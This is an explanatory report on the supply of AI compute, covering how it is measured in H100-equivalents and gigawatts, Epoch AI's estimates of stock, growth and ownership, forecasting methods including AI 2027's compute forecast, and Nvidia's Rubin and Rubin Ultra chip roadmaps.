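# Projecting the future supply of AI compute: chips, software, power, quantum computers and networks

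## What is AI compute, and how much of it exists?

AI compute is the computing power available to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Almost all of it comes from AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for the parallel arithmetic that AI needs. The main families are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. The AI compute supply of the world, or of one country, is the total computing power of its installed chips suited to AI. This supply limits how large a model developers can train and how many people can then use it.

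A neural network is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Running the network means multiplying those weights by other numbers and adding up the results. Most of the multiplications do not depend on each other, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do thousands at once, while a traditional processor (CPU) does far fewer at a time. Definitions of AI compute start from this difference but vary in which chips they count. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, counts any chip at least about a quarter as efficient as Nvidia's H100. The A100, Nvidia's best chip in 2021, is just above that threshold.

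The chips are used both to create models, which is called training, and to run the finished models, which is called inference. During training, many chips together process a huge amount of text, images or other data and adjust the model's weights as they go. During inference, a language model produces its output in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The same chip can usually do either job, so it is hard to tell from the number of chips how their owners divide them between the two.

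### Operations, number formats and memory

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of them a chip does per second. That number depends on the number format. A 16-bit format can distinguish 65,536 values, an 8-bit format 256 and a 4-bit format 16. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they need less memory and circuitry, so halving the bits usually doubles the peak number of operations per second. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8 bits and about half that at 16. If a new chip's 4-bit figure is compared with an old chip's 16-bit figure, a factor of four usually comes from the format alone.

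*AI Chip Sales*, an open database from the research organisation Epoch AI, measures compute in 8-bit operations throughout. Epoch AI's reason is that inference and the training runs of major laboratories now widely use that format.

A processor also needs data from memory before it can do any arithmetic, so AI processors sit next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from a policy institute, shows six stacks around the H100's processor. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can pass between memory and processor each second. It matters most in inference, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for every new token and does relatively little arithmetic on each number it reads. A chip with too little bandwidth therefore spends much of its time waiting for data, however high its FLOP/s.

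### Counting in H100-equivalents and in gigawatts

Since the chips differ so much, a plain count of them is not informative. Epoch AI converts each type into H100-equivalents (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of that chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPU v7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. For chips without 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a companion database, uses the 16-bit figure. All of these figures come from specification sheets. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, yet each H200 counts as exactly one H100e because the two chips do arithmetic at the same speed. Epoch AI has since built a separate index for inference that accounts for memory and the links between chips, according to its *AI chips*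 page.

The other common unit is the gigawatt (GW) of AI capacity, the electrical power that the hardware can draw. Figures in GW differ in what they include. Chip power counts only the accelerators, at their maximum sustained draw. IT power adds the rest of the computing equipment, and facility power also adds cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* converts IT power to facility power by multiplying by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. The ratio of facility power to chip power is much larger, at roughly 2 in the chip sales database and 2.5 in Epoch AI's estimate of total AI power demand. One gigawatt of chips may therefore need a grid connection of 2 to 2.5 GW.

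The two units can rank the same hardware very differently. The table gives rated chip power from Epoch AI's sales data, excluding servers and cooling. The last column shows rated chip power divided by computing power.

| Chip | H100e per chip | Chip power (watts) | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 400 | 1,270 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 700 | 700 |
| Nvidia H20 (for China) | 0.15 | 400 | 2,670 |
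| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 0.35 | 400 | about 1,150 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 0.77 | 700 | about 910 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.53 | 1,200 | 475 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.33 | 960 | 410 |

The choice of unit matters most for China. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, measured in H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Much of that compute comes from Huawei's chips and the H20, which Nvidia weakened heavily to satisfy American export rules. All of these chips need more power per operation than the newest American designs. In the sales table, the chips that Nvidia and Huawei sold to the Chinese market make up about 6% of world H100e but 12% of world chip power. The true shares are slightly lower, at just over 5% and between 11% and 12%, because the table's last quarter is incomplete for Nvidia and Google. The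 H100e share is the better guide to how much AI work China's chips can do, and the power share is the better guide to how much electricity they need.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the world's largest site, has 1.475 million H100e on 1,246 MW. Horinger therefore has 14% of Colossus 2's power but only 5.5% of its computing capacity.

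The 5% excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's newer estimate, based on customs records, is that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 is in China, including Chinese-made chips. The two figures can differ because the first counts chips by buyer and the second by where they ended up, but the gap is large enough that neither should be treated as accurate to the percentage point.

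### How Epoch AI estimates the stock

Chipmakers do not publish regular counts of the chips they sell, so Epoch AI has to estimate them from financial data. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data describes the steps for Nvidia, the largest seller. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. In the fiscal year to January 2025, this revenue was $102.3 billion, including a little from software and cloud services. Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, based mostly on what Nvidia's executives told investors, and divides each model's share by its estimated average price to get the number of chips sold. It then multiplies the number of chips of each model by that model's H100e.

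Price is the least certain input when estimating the number of chips from sales. Epoch AI estimates that H100s and H200s sold for $25,000 to $32,000 each in 2024, so a billion dollars of sales could represent anywhere from about 31,000 to 40,000 chips.

Nvidia's shipment figures provide an outside check on Epoch AI's estimates. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100 and H200) and 3 million chips from the next generation, Blackwell, through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low, and Epoch AI has not fully resolved why. It may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set the Blackwell price too high. This is a good result for a method that starts from company accounts, but the check covers only Nvidia.

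The evidence for the other designers is thinner. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements, then divides it by an estimated price per chip to get the number of chips. It bases that price on the cost of the parts and Broadcom's likely profit margin. The Amazon figures rely on one disclosure of Trainium2 volumes and on the size of known data centres. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates, and in its own table it describes the resulting error ranges as "relatively unprincipled". Where it does model uncertainty, the top of most of its 90% intervals for a chip type is about twice the bottom.

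The estimate also has errors unrelated to price. The data begin in 2022 for Nvidia and Google, and only in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and they mostly leave out smaller designers. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, which is reasonable while the last two years of sales make up most of the total. A larger problem is the delay between sale and use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if chips take one quarter to go into operation, or about 12 million if they take two. Epoch AI does not know which delay is closer to the real one.

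As a second line of evidence, Epoch AI estimates the size of individual sites from permits, company disclosures and satellite images of cooling equipment. The 99 sites it covered in late November 2026 had an estimated 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overheads. Its power estimate for a site is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The site data can be used to check the sales data but cannot yet replace them, because they cover only some of the world's AI compute. In September 2026, the 86 sites then covered held an estimated 44% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page.

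### The size of the stock and its growth

The stock of AI compute is all the compute installed at a given date, and additions are the compute newly installed in a period, such as a quarter. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly sales stand in for additions, and total sales to date stand in for the stock.

*Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, from The Decoder, reported that when Epoch AI first released the sales database in January 2026, the total was over 15 million H100e and the hardware needed over 10 GW. The 10 GW covers only the chips, because the chips in the table sold through September 2025 have a combined rated power of about 11 GW. Multiplying that 11 GW by the factor of 2.5 for everything around the chips gives about 27 GW of facility power.

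The table below sums the one above by year, in millions of H100e. Its last row uses Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of 2025.

| Year | Sold in the year | Total sold by year's end | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 5.6x |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 4.4x |
| 2025 | 13 to 14 | about 20 | about 3x |

Epoch AI has published two growth rates for these data that look incompatible. In early 2026 it reported that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. In October 2026 it reported that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. At these rates, total capacity doubles every seven months and quarterly additions double every nine (12 months × ln 2 ÷ ln of the yearly factor).

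Epoch AI fitted the 3.3x to quarterly sales, not to the total stock, so the two rates measure the same thing over different periods. Sales rose from 0.09 million H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 0.53 million a year later, a sixfold surge that followed ChatGPT and the launch of the H100. From the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 they rose from 0.92 million to 3.9 million, or 2.6x a year. A trend fitted to the slow 2022, the surge and the slower growth afterwards gives a little over 3x a year.

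The patchy coverage probably also pushes the longer trend up somewhat, because Amazon, AMD and Huawei all enter the table in the first quarter of 2024. They made up about 25% of the compute sold that quarter, and the trend is fitted to quarterly sales. Epoch AI considers the effect on the growth rate minimal because these makers accounted for less than 10% of total production at that point, but that figure is their share of the cumulative total. A trend that starts in 2024 avoids the jump, so 2.5x is the better estimate of the recent pace.

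Growth in the total stock of AI compute lags behind growth in additions. After a surge in additions, the old stock is small compared with the new deliveries, so the total keeps growing quickly even as additions grow more slowly. That is why the stock still grew 4.4x in 2024 and tripled in 2025. If additions kept growing at 2.5x a year, the stock's growth would fall towards the same rate, and this seems to be happening. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page listed annual growth in compute capacity as 2.6x.

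At these rates, the world's chipmakers had probably sold over 40 million H100e by the autumn of 2026. Multiplying the 16 million sold by September 2025 by 2.6 gives about 42 million a year later. Starting from 20 million at the end of 2025, and assuming that sales in each quarter of 2026 were 2.5 times those of the same quarter in 2025, gives about 44 million. Broadcom's TPU shipments alone reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, more than the combined sales of all the designers in the table in the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI estimated that AI was using tens of gigawatts of power in mid-2026, comparable to New York State's peak demand of around 31 GW.

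Growth may be slowing further. Epoch AI sees some sign of this within the period since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The October data are also hard to interpret because Nvidia had begun to ship its next generation of chips, Rubin, but had not yet booked any revenue from it.

### Owners and the largest sites

Most of this hardware belongs to hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had around 5 million H100e, about a quarter of the total and nearly five times as much as all Chinese companies combined. Almost 4 million of that came from its own TPUs.

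OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, so it appears under those companies in the ownership data. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the compute then in operation. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably account for less than half of the total. The rest goes to other cloud customers, smaller developers, and systems such as those that choose the posts and ads on social media.

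The largest data centres have grown faster than the amount of compute added worldwide. Epoch AI finds that the highest computing capacity at any single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when Google's Papillion site was the largest, with 80,000 H100e. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, had 300,000 H100e by June 2025, and Meta's Prometheus had 760,000 by May 2026. The highest power capacity at any single site has doubled every ten months, more slowly than computing capacity because each new generation of chips does more work per watt.

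Colossus 2 took the lead in the summer of 2026. Its owner is SpaceXAI, formed when the rocket company SpaceX acquired the AI developer xAI. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page, workers were clearing land there in February 2025, and by June 2026 the site had about 1.1 million H100e. The Memphis site now has 1.475 million H100e, nearly as much computing power as all the AI chips that Nvidia and Google added worldwide in 2022 and 2023.

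## How do forecasters project future supply?

Forecasters project the supply of AI compute in four main ways. They extend a past trend, model the scarcest input to chip production, count data centres under construction, or work back from what buyers can pay. The best-known forecasts combine these methods.

### Extending a trend

The simplest projection takes a past growth rate and applies it to every future year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, does this with three rates. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5x a year and spending on computing hardware about 2.5x, which together give 3.75x a year for physical compute. More efficient algorithms contribute another factor of 3. Effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since a base year, therefore grows 11.25x a year, which the report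 rounds down to 10x. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 10 billion in ten years. The uncertainties in the three rates also multiply, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

Projections also depend on the period used to measure past growth. AI chip sales in 2025 came to about 13.5 million H100e. If they keep growing at 2.5x a year, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* figure for the period since 2024, chipmakers will sell 1.3 billion H100e in 2030. At 3.3x a year, Epoch AI's figure for the period since 2022, they will sell 5.3 billion, about four times as many.

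A constant growth rate also leaves out reasons growth might slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes two. Larger projects take longer to go from the first decision to a working product, and investors who are unsure of their returns tend to wait and see what one round of spending earns before they pay for the next.

### Modelling the tightest bottleneck

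An AI chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, and then a powered building to run in. A surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. An online calculator from Stanford reduces this to a formula:

growth of supply = the smallest of the growth rates of chips, memory, energy and networking

If memory output grows by 40% a year and every other input doubles, compute grows by only 40%. In practice the inputs affect each other, because more chips need more electricity, and a shortage raises prices, which helps pay for new factories.

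This method can anticipate a slowdown that is not yet visible in the data, but it needs an estimate of how fast each supplier can expand. Those estimates can be very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* used manufacturers' plans for packaging and memory to estimate that about 100 million H100e could be available for training by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

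### Counting projects

Large data centres take years to build, and their permits and construction sites are visible long before the chips arrive. *Frontier data center power* lists the sites that Epoch AI expects to set future records, including Meta's Hyperion in January 2028, Amazon's New Carlisle campus in March and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin in May. Fairwater should then have about a third more power than Hyperion. In a broader count, the International Energy Agency found 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, according to Morales (2026) in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The 50 GW could be IT power or facility power.

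A count of announced sites works best for the next two or three years. After that it is usually too low, because developers have not yet announced most of the later sites. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart of Epoch AI's site data, goes flat after 2029, and Globaia warns that the flattening is "the edge of the dataset" and not a forecast. Counts can also be too high, because developers delay or abandon some projects.

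A few large announcements can change the total considerably. *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario about Europe's position in AI, counts almost 21 GW of site capacity by 2031 from existing and announced European sites. An earlier draft had just over 17 GW. France's share of the total rose from 24% to 37% between the two versions, which is enough to explain the whole increase.

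### Working back from what buyers can pay

Forecasters can also split growth in new compute into growth in spending and growth in compute per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that hyperscalers' capital spending grows about 70% a year and that chips' cost-effectiveness improves about 30% a year. Together, these rates imply that new compute grows about 2.2x a year (1.7 × 1.3).

New compute grew faster than this in 2025, at 2.7x. One likely reason is that the companies were also shifting their budgets towards AI. AI 2027 projected that AI servers would rise from 55% of Microsoft's capital spending in 2024 to 70% in 2025, and from 33% to 48% of Amazon's. Such a shift adds to growth only until nearly all of the budget goes to AI.

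The hardest input to estimate is how much investors will be willing to spend. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, based its scenarios on earlier investment booms, including the spread of personal computers and the dot-com years. In its most aggressive scenario, cumulative capital spending could reach $2.35 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, and at that rate the industry would spend $2.35 trillion in under two and a half years.

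Consultancies often estimate demand instead of supply. Bain suggests that the world's computing needs could reach 200 GW by 2030. McKinsey expects demand for data-centre capacity to almost triple by then, with about 70% of it coming from AI. These figures describe what customers would use, which may be more than the industry can build. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. As long as that continues, production limits are a better guide to supply than demand is.

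### The AI 2027 forecast, step by step

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, published its compute forecast in April 2025. The forecast is mainly a bottleneck model, but it extrapolates a trend for chip efficiency. The group projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow about 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.

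Part of this growth comes from better chips. AI 2027 expected Nvidia's Rubin to do six times as many 16-bit operations per second as the H100. Rubin would also use about 2.4 times as much silicon, so performance per unit of chip area would rise only 2.5x. That is about 1.35x a year over three years, which matches the historical trend.

The other part comes from making more chips. AI 2027 examined three inputs: processor wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, looked plentiful because AI accelerators had used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023. HBM and packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, were in much shorter supply. AI 2027 assumed that raw capacity for both would double every year, then divided by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. This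 gives growth of about 1.65x a year, which AI 2027 used for chip output as a whole because wafers were not the limit.

The assumption about difficulty has a large effect. Without it, the total would grow by 2 × 1.35 = 2.7x a year and pass 150 million H100e by the end of 2027. However, the 1.65x a year that results from the assumption is close to the 1.6x a year that TSMC had announced for packaging.

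The forecast by year is below. Chip area and H100e are in millions, and power includes cooling and other overheads.

| Year | Chip area made (H100-sized chips) | Performance per area (H100 = 1) | H100e added | Total H100e | Data-centre spending | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0.66 | 2 | 4 | $110 billion | 5 GW |
| 2024 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 5 | 8.5 | $270 billion | 9 GW |
| 2025 | 9 | 1.22 | 11 | 18 | $400 billion | 15 GW |
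| 2026 | 16 | 1.64 | 25 | 40 | $600 billion | 29 GW |
| 2027 | 25 | 2.4 | 60 | 100 | $1 trillion | 62 GW |

The 2027 figures show how the columns are related. Multiplying a chip area of 25 million by a performance of 2.4 gives 60 million H100e, and adding the 40 million from the year before gives 100 million. AI 2027 puts power at 550 watts per H100e that year. If this applies only to the new chips, they need 33 GW, and adding the earlier 29 GW gives 62 GW.

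The spending column fits less well. At the forecast's cost of $15,000 per H100e, 60 million H100e would cost $900 billion, close to the $1 trillion shown. In 2025, though, 11 million at $25,000 each would cost $275 billion, well short of the $400 billion shown.

The headline growth rate is also slightly too low for the end point. Over the 33 months from March 2025, growth of 2.25x a year turns 10 million H100e into 93 million, which is 7 million short. About 5 million of that gap arises because AI 2027 expected leading companies to automate some chip design in 2027, which raised that year's performance figure from 2.2 to 2.4. Otherwise the supply forecast depends little on the scenario's dramatic predictions about AI progress.

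AI 2027 projected that this pace would slow after 2027, because AI chips would need so many wafers that growth in chip output would fall from 1.65x to around 1.25x a year. With efficiency still improving at 1.35x a year, the compute added each year would then grow about 1.7x.

### From world supply to one company's supply

A single developer's compute can grow faster than the world's if its share of the total rises. AI 2027 projected that the leading AI company's share would grow about 1.5x a year, from around 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20% three years later. With the world total growing 2.25x a year, the company's compute would grow 2.25 × 1.5 = 3.4x a year, or about 40x over the three years. Starting from AI 2027's estimate of 460,000 H100e for OpenAI, that gives about 18 million H100e.

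More recent data roughly support the 1.5x figure for Anthropic. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, while the world's capacity had grown 2.6x in a year. If computing power grows in line with spending, Anthropic's share of world capacity is growing about 1.5x a year and OpenAI's about 1.15x. The comparison is rough because rental prices change. They rose by about 30% in early 2026, so each dollar bought less. Epoch AI now also estimates each developer's compute directly. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, these estimates leave out capacity that a parent company rents to others. Google chips that Anthropic rents, for example, do not count towards Google DeepMind.

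A company's share cannot grow indefinitely. Epoch AI made this argument in May 2026 with a simple example, which follows from the formula:

share after *t* years = share today × (company's growth ÷ world's growth)^*t*

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% after five. Soon afterwards they would have all the world's AI compute and could grow only as fast as the total.

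To keep growing at 4x a year after that, they would need the whole industry to grow at 4x. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending would have to more than double every year, even with better chips. At its figure of 30% more computing power per dollar each year, spending would have to triple annually (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3), from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to $9 trillion in 2029. Since $1 trillion is almost 1% of the world's annual output, Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

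The recent growth of a leading laboratory is therefore a poor basis for forecasting world supply, because part of that growth came from taking a larger share of that supply. OpenAI's plans imply slower growth in power. It had 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its capacity would grow 2.5x a year, compared with 3x in 2024 and 2025.

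### What an early slowdown does to the total

Juijn and colleagues extend the forecast to 2031, when they project about 370 GW of AI data-centre capacity, including cooling and other overheads. That is roughly twelve times the 30 GW or so they start from at the beginning of 2026. Computing power would grow by more than that, because newer chips do more work per watt. They assume that growth in capacity slows from around 2.2x a year to 1.25x by 2031, mainly because of limits on the machines that print the finest chip patterns. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, speaking on the Dwarkesh Podcast, also expects ASML, the only maker of these machines, to be the main constraint by 2030.

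The total depends on how soon growth slows, as well as on the starting and final growth rates. Both paths below start at 30 GW and grow 2.2x in the first year and 1.25x in the last. The yearly rates are illustrative.

| End of year | Early slowdown: growth | Early slowdown: total | Even slowdown: growth | Even slowdown: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | 30 GW | – | 30 GW |
| 2026 | 2.20x | 66 GW | 2.20x | 66 GW |
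| 2027 | 1.75x | 116 GW | 2.01x | 133 GW |
| 2028 | 1.50x | 173 GW | 1.82x | 241 GW |
| 2029 | 1.35x | 234 GW | 1.63x | 394 GW |
| 2030 | 1.27x | 297 GW | 1.44x | 567 GW |
| 2031 | 1.25x | 371 GW | 1.25x | 708 GW |

The path with the early slowdown ends at about 370 GW, as in *Europe 2031*, and the other ends at nearly twice that. An early slowdown lowers the total because more of the years are slow; the order of the yearly growth factors doesn't affect the total. If growth stayed at 2.2x a year throughout, the total in 2031 would be about 3,400 GW.

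A separate bottleneck model fits the lower path better. The energy-data company Enverus expects the AI chips made in 2030 to need 25 GW, with a range of 18 to 35 GW, as EnergyNow (2026) reported. Its 2023 figure of about 1.2 GW is close to the rated power of the chips alone, so the 2030 figure probably also excludes cooling and other equipment. Multiplying 25 GW by the usual factor of 2 to 2.5 gives 50 to 63 GW of new facility power. The path with the early slowdown adds 63 GW in 2030, while the one with the even slowdown adds 173 GW, about twice the amount implied by the top of Enverus's range.

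*Europe 2031* draws on forecasts by the AI Futures Project, which also produced AI 2027, so the two are not fully independent. Juijn and colleagues took the project's 2025 figures, which reached 435 GW by 2030, and lowered them in line with newer work that the project had not yet published. Going from 62 GW in 2027 to 435 GW in 2030 would require growth of 1.9x a year, which is hard to reconcile with the wafer shortage forecast in AI 2027.

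The earlier draft of *Europe 2031* has the clearest public record of the newer forecast, giving the AI Futures Project's estimate as 300 GW by 2030. The draft extends this to 373 GW in 2031 using a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off towards a ceiling. The growth rate for 2031 is therefore about 1.25x (373 ÷ 300). This rate comes from the shape of the fitted curve, so it is weaker evidence about chip production in 2031 than a separate estimate of factory capacity would be.

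According to the draft, the new forecast was to accompany a scenario called *AI 2030*. The AI Futures Project's next scenario was instead *AI 2040*, which came out in July 2026 and describes what the group recommends rather than what it predicts. A later post, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), shows that the group had not updated the input data in its model of AI progress since December 2025. One of the three forecasters had since become more optimistic about AI capital spending, so a revised compute forecast might well be higher.

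## What will the next generations of AI chips add?

AI 2027 treats better chips as a steady gain of 1.35x a year per unit of silicon. In practice, new designs arrive every year or two, and each combines several kinds of improvement. Smaller transistors let each square millimetre of silicon do more work. Joining several pieces of silicon into one chip makes the chip faster but uses more of the factories' output. Shorter number formats raise the headline speed further. A forecaster who projects silicon output separately has to exclude the gain from larger chips to avoid counting the same silicon twice.

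### From the H100 to Rubin

Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, reached customers in the autumn of 2026, four years after the H100. Its headline speed is 50 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for 4-bit inference. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic and reaches about 2 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits, so the headline gain is 25x. That gain is the product of the factors below.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
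| More silicon in each chip | 2.4x | 2.4x |
| More transistors per unit of silicon | 1.75x | 4.2x |
| More 8-bit operations per transistor | 2.1x | 8.75x |
| 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers | 2x | 17.5x |
| Compression during inference | 1.4x | 25x |

Rubin has 336 billion transistors on two dies (single pieces of silicon), according to Nvidia, while the H100 has 80 billion on one. That 4.2x increase is reliable, but how much of it comes from more silicon area and how much from denser transistors is an estimate. The table uses AI 2027's figure of 2.4x for silicon area, which implies a density gain of 1.75x. This is close to the 1.7x that AI 2027 expected from TSMC's move to its 3-nanometre process. If Rubin has only twice the H100's silicon area, its transistors are 2.1 times as dense.

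Gains per unit of silicon at a fixed format come from the second and third rows. Together they give about 3.65x in four years, or 1.38x a year, which is very close to the forecast's trend.

Blackwell, the generation between the H100 and Rubin, got faster without finer transistors. Epoch AI places Blackwell's B200 in TSMC's 5-nanometre family, the same as the H100. Nvidia put two dies in each package, which brought the transistor count to 208 billion, 2.6 times the H100's, and 8-bit speed rose by almost the same factor. Rubin then moved to 3 nanometres. Epoch AI's central estimates are $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer and $18,500 for a 4-nanometre one, so the finer process raises the cost of a wafer by about 8%, far less than it raises the number of transistors.

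The gain in the third row of the table is the least likely to repeat. Nvidia's specifications give Rubin about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits. That is four times the H100's speed, an increase slightly smaller than the growth in transistors. The extra 2.1x appears only at 8 bits and below, so Nvidia has probably given low-precision arithmetic a larger share of the chip. Speed at 64 bits, which matters for scientific simulation, fell slightly. AI 2027 expected 6x at 16 bits, which was too high for 16-bit work and too low for 8-bit work.

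The speed in the last row depends on the data. Nvidia gives 35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for dense 4-bit arithmetic, in which the chip carries out every multiplication. The figure of 50 × 10¹⁵ applies to inference with what Nvidia calls adaptive compression, which speeds up a model only to the extent that its numbers can be compressed without harming the output.

### Memory and larger groups of chips

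Memory has improved much less than arithmetic. The H100 reads its 80 gigabytes of memory at 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s). Rubin has 288 gigabytes, and Nvidia first specified a speed of 22 TB/s. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) reported that by the autumn of 2026 Nvidia had lowered this to 19.2 TB/s, and the speed of each chip's links to its neighbours from 3.6 to 3.0 TB/s. Rubin's arithmetic speed stayed at 50 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a count in H100e doesn't reflect either cut.

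Suppose a model has 50 billion weights stored at 8 bits, so the chip must read 50 gigabytes for each new token. For a single user, memory bandwidth limits an H100 to 67 tokens per second and Rubin to 384. Storing the weights at 4 bits halves the data to read and raises Rubin's limit to 768. The total gain is about 11x, well under the headline 25x. When the chip serves many users at once, it can use each weight it reads for all of them, so its arithmetic speed matters more.

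The cut was larger in Rubin's eight-chip server. HardverFokusz.hu's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026) gives the server 130 TB/s of memory bandwidth, down from 176, and 2 terabytes of memory, down from 2.3. That is about 16 TB/s per chip, so the two versions sold under the same name differ noticeably.

Large models do not fit on one chip, and the chips that share a model constantly exchange intermediate results. H100 servers join eight chips with Nvidia's fastest links, while Blackwell and Rubin racks join 72. On the revised figures, a board with two Rubin chips can exchange 6 TB/s with the rest of its rack and 0.9 TB/s with systems outside it. Joining more chips in one group does not increase the number of operations per second each can perform, but they spend less time waiting for each other's results.

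This helps explain why makers' claims for whole systems exceed the gains per chip. According to Nvidia, Rubin racks can train a model with a quarter as many chips as Blackwell and produce tokens at a tenth of the cost. The training claim is plausible, since dense 4-bit speed rose 3.5x. The tenfold claim is much harder to explain by the hardware, because memory bandwidth rose only about 2.4x. For a smaller system with four Rubin chips, Nvidia claims an inference gain of up to 8x over the H100's generation, which predates Blackwell. Gains that vary this much depend heavily on the model and settings chosen, so they are a poor input for a supply forecast.

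### The roadmaps in December 2026

Nvidia is now selling Rubin in volume. It announced on 17 November that its 72-chip rack had shipped, and *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put the platform's first sales at about a sixth of the quarter's revenue.

The next step, Rubin Ultra, is due in 2027, but its design is in doubt. Nvidia planned to put four compute dies in each package and join 144 packages in a new rack called Kyber. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version and kept a two-die version with about half the performance, according to 龙, in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*. It also said that Kyber had slipped by more than a year to 2028. The obstacle is a 78-layer circuit board that replaces more than 20,000 cables between the processors and the switches. Nvidia also dropped a stopgap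 that joined two existing racks back to back, after cloud companies objected, as James (2026) also reported in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*.

*PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia denied the delay, and in November Nvidia again described its roadmap as on track. The reports of a delay all trace back to SemiAnalysis, so having several of them adds little evidence.

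Separate evidence indicates that Nvidia is reconsidering Rubin Ultra's memory. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) linked tests of smaller configurations to a worsening shortage of HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* said one test design had only 192 gigabytes, a third less than Rubin has today. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported a move from stacks of twelve memory layers to stacks of eight. If each layer's capacity stays the same, an eight-layer stack holds a third less data, but it can keep the same bandwidth because bandwidth depends mainly on the connections at the stack's base.

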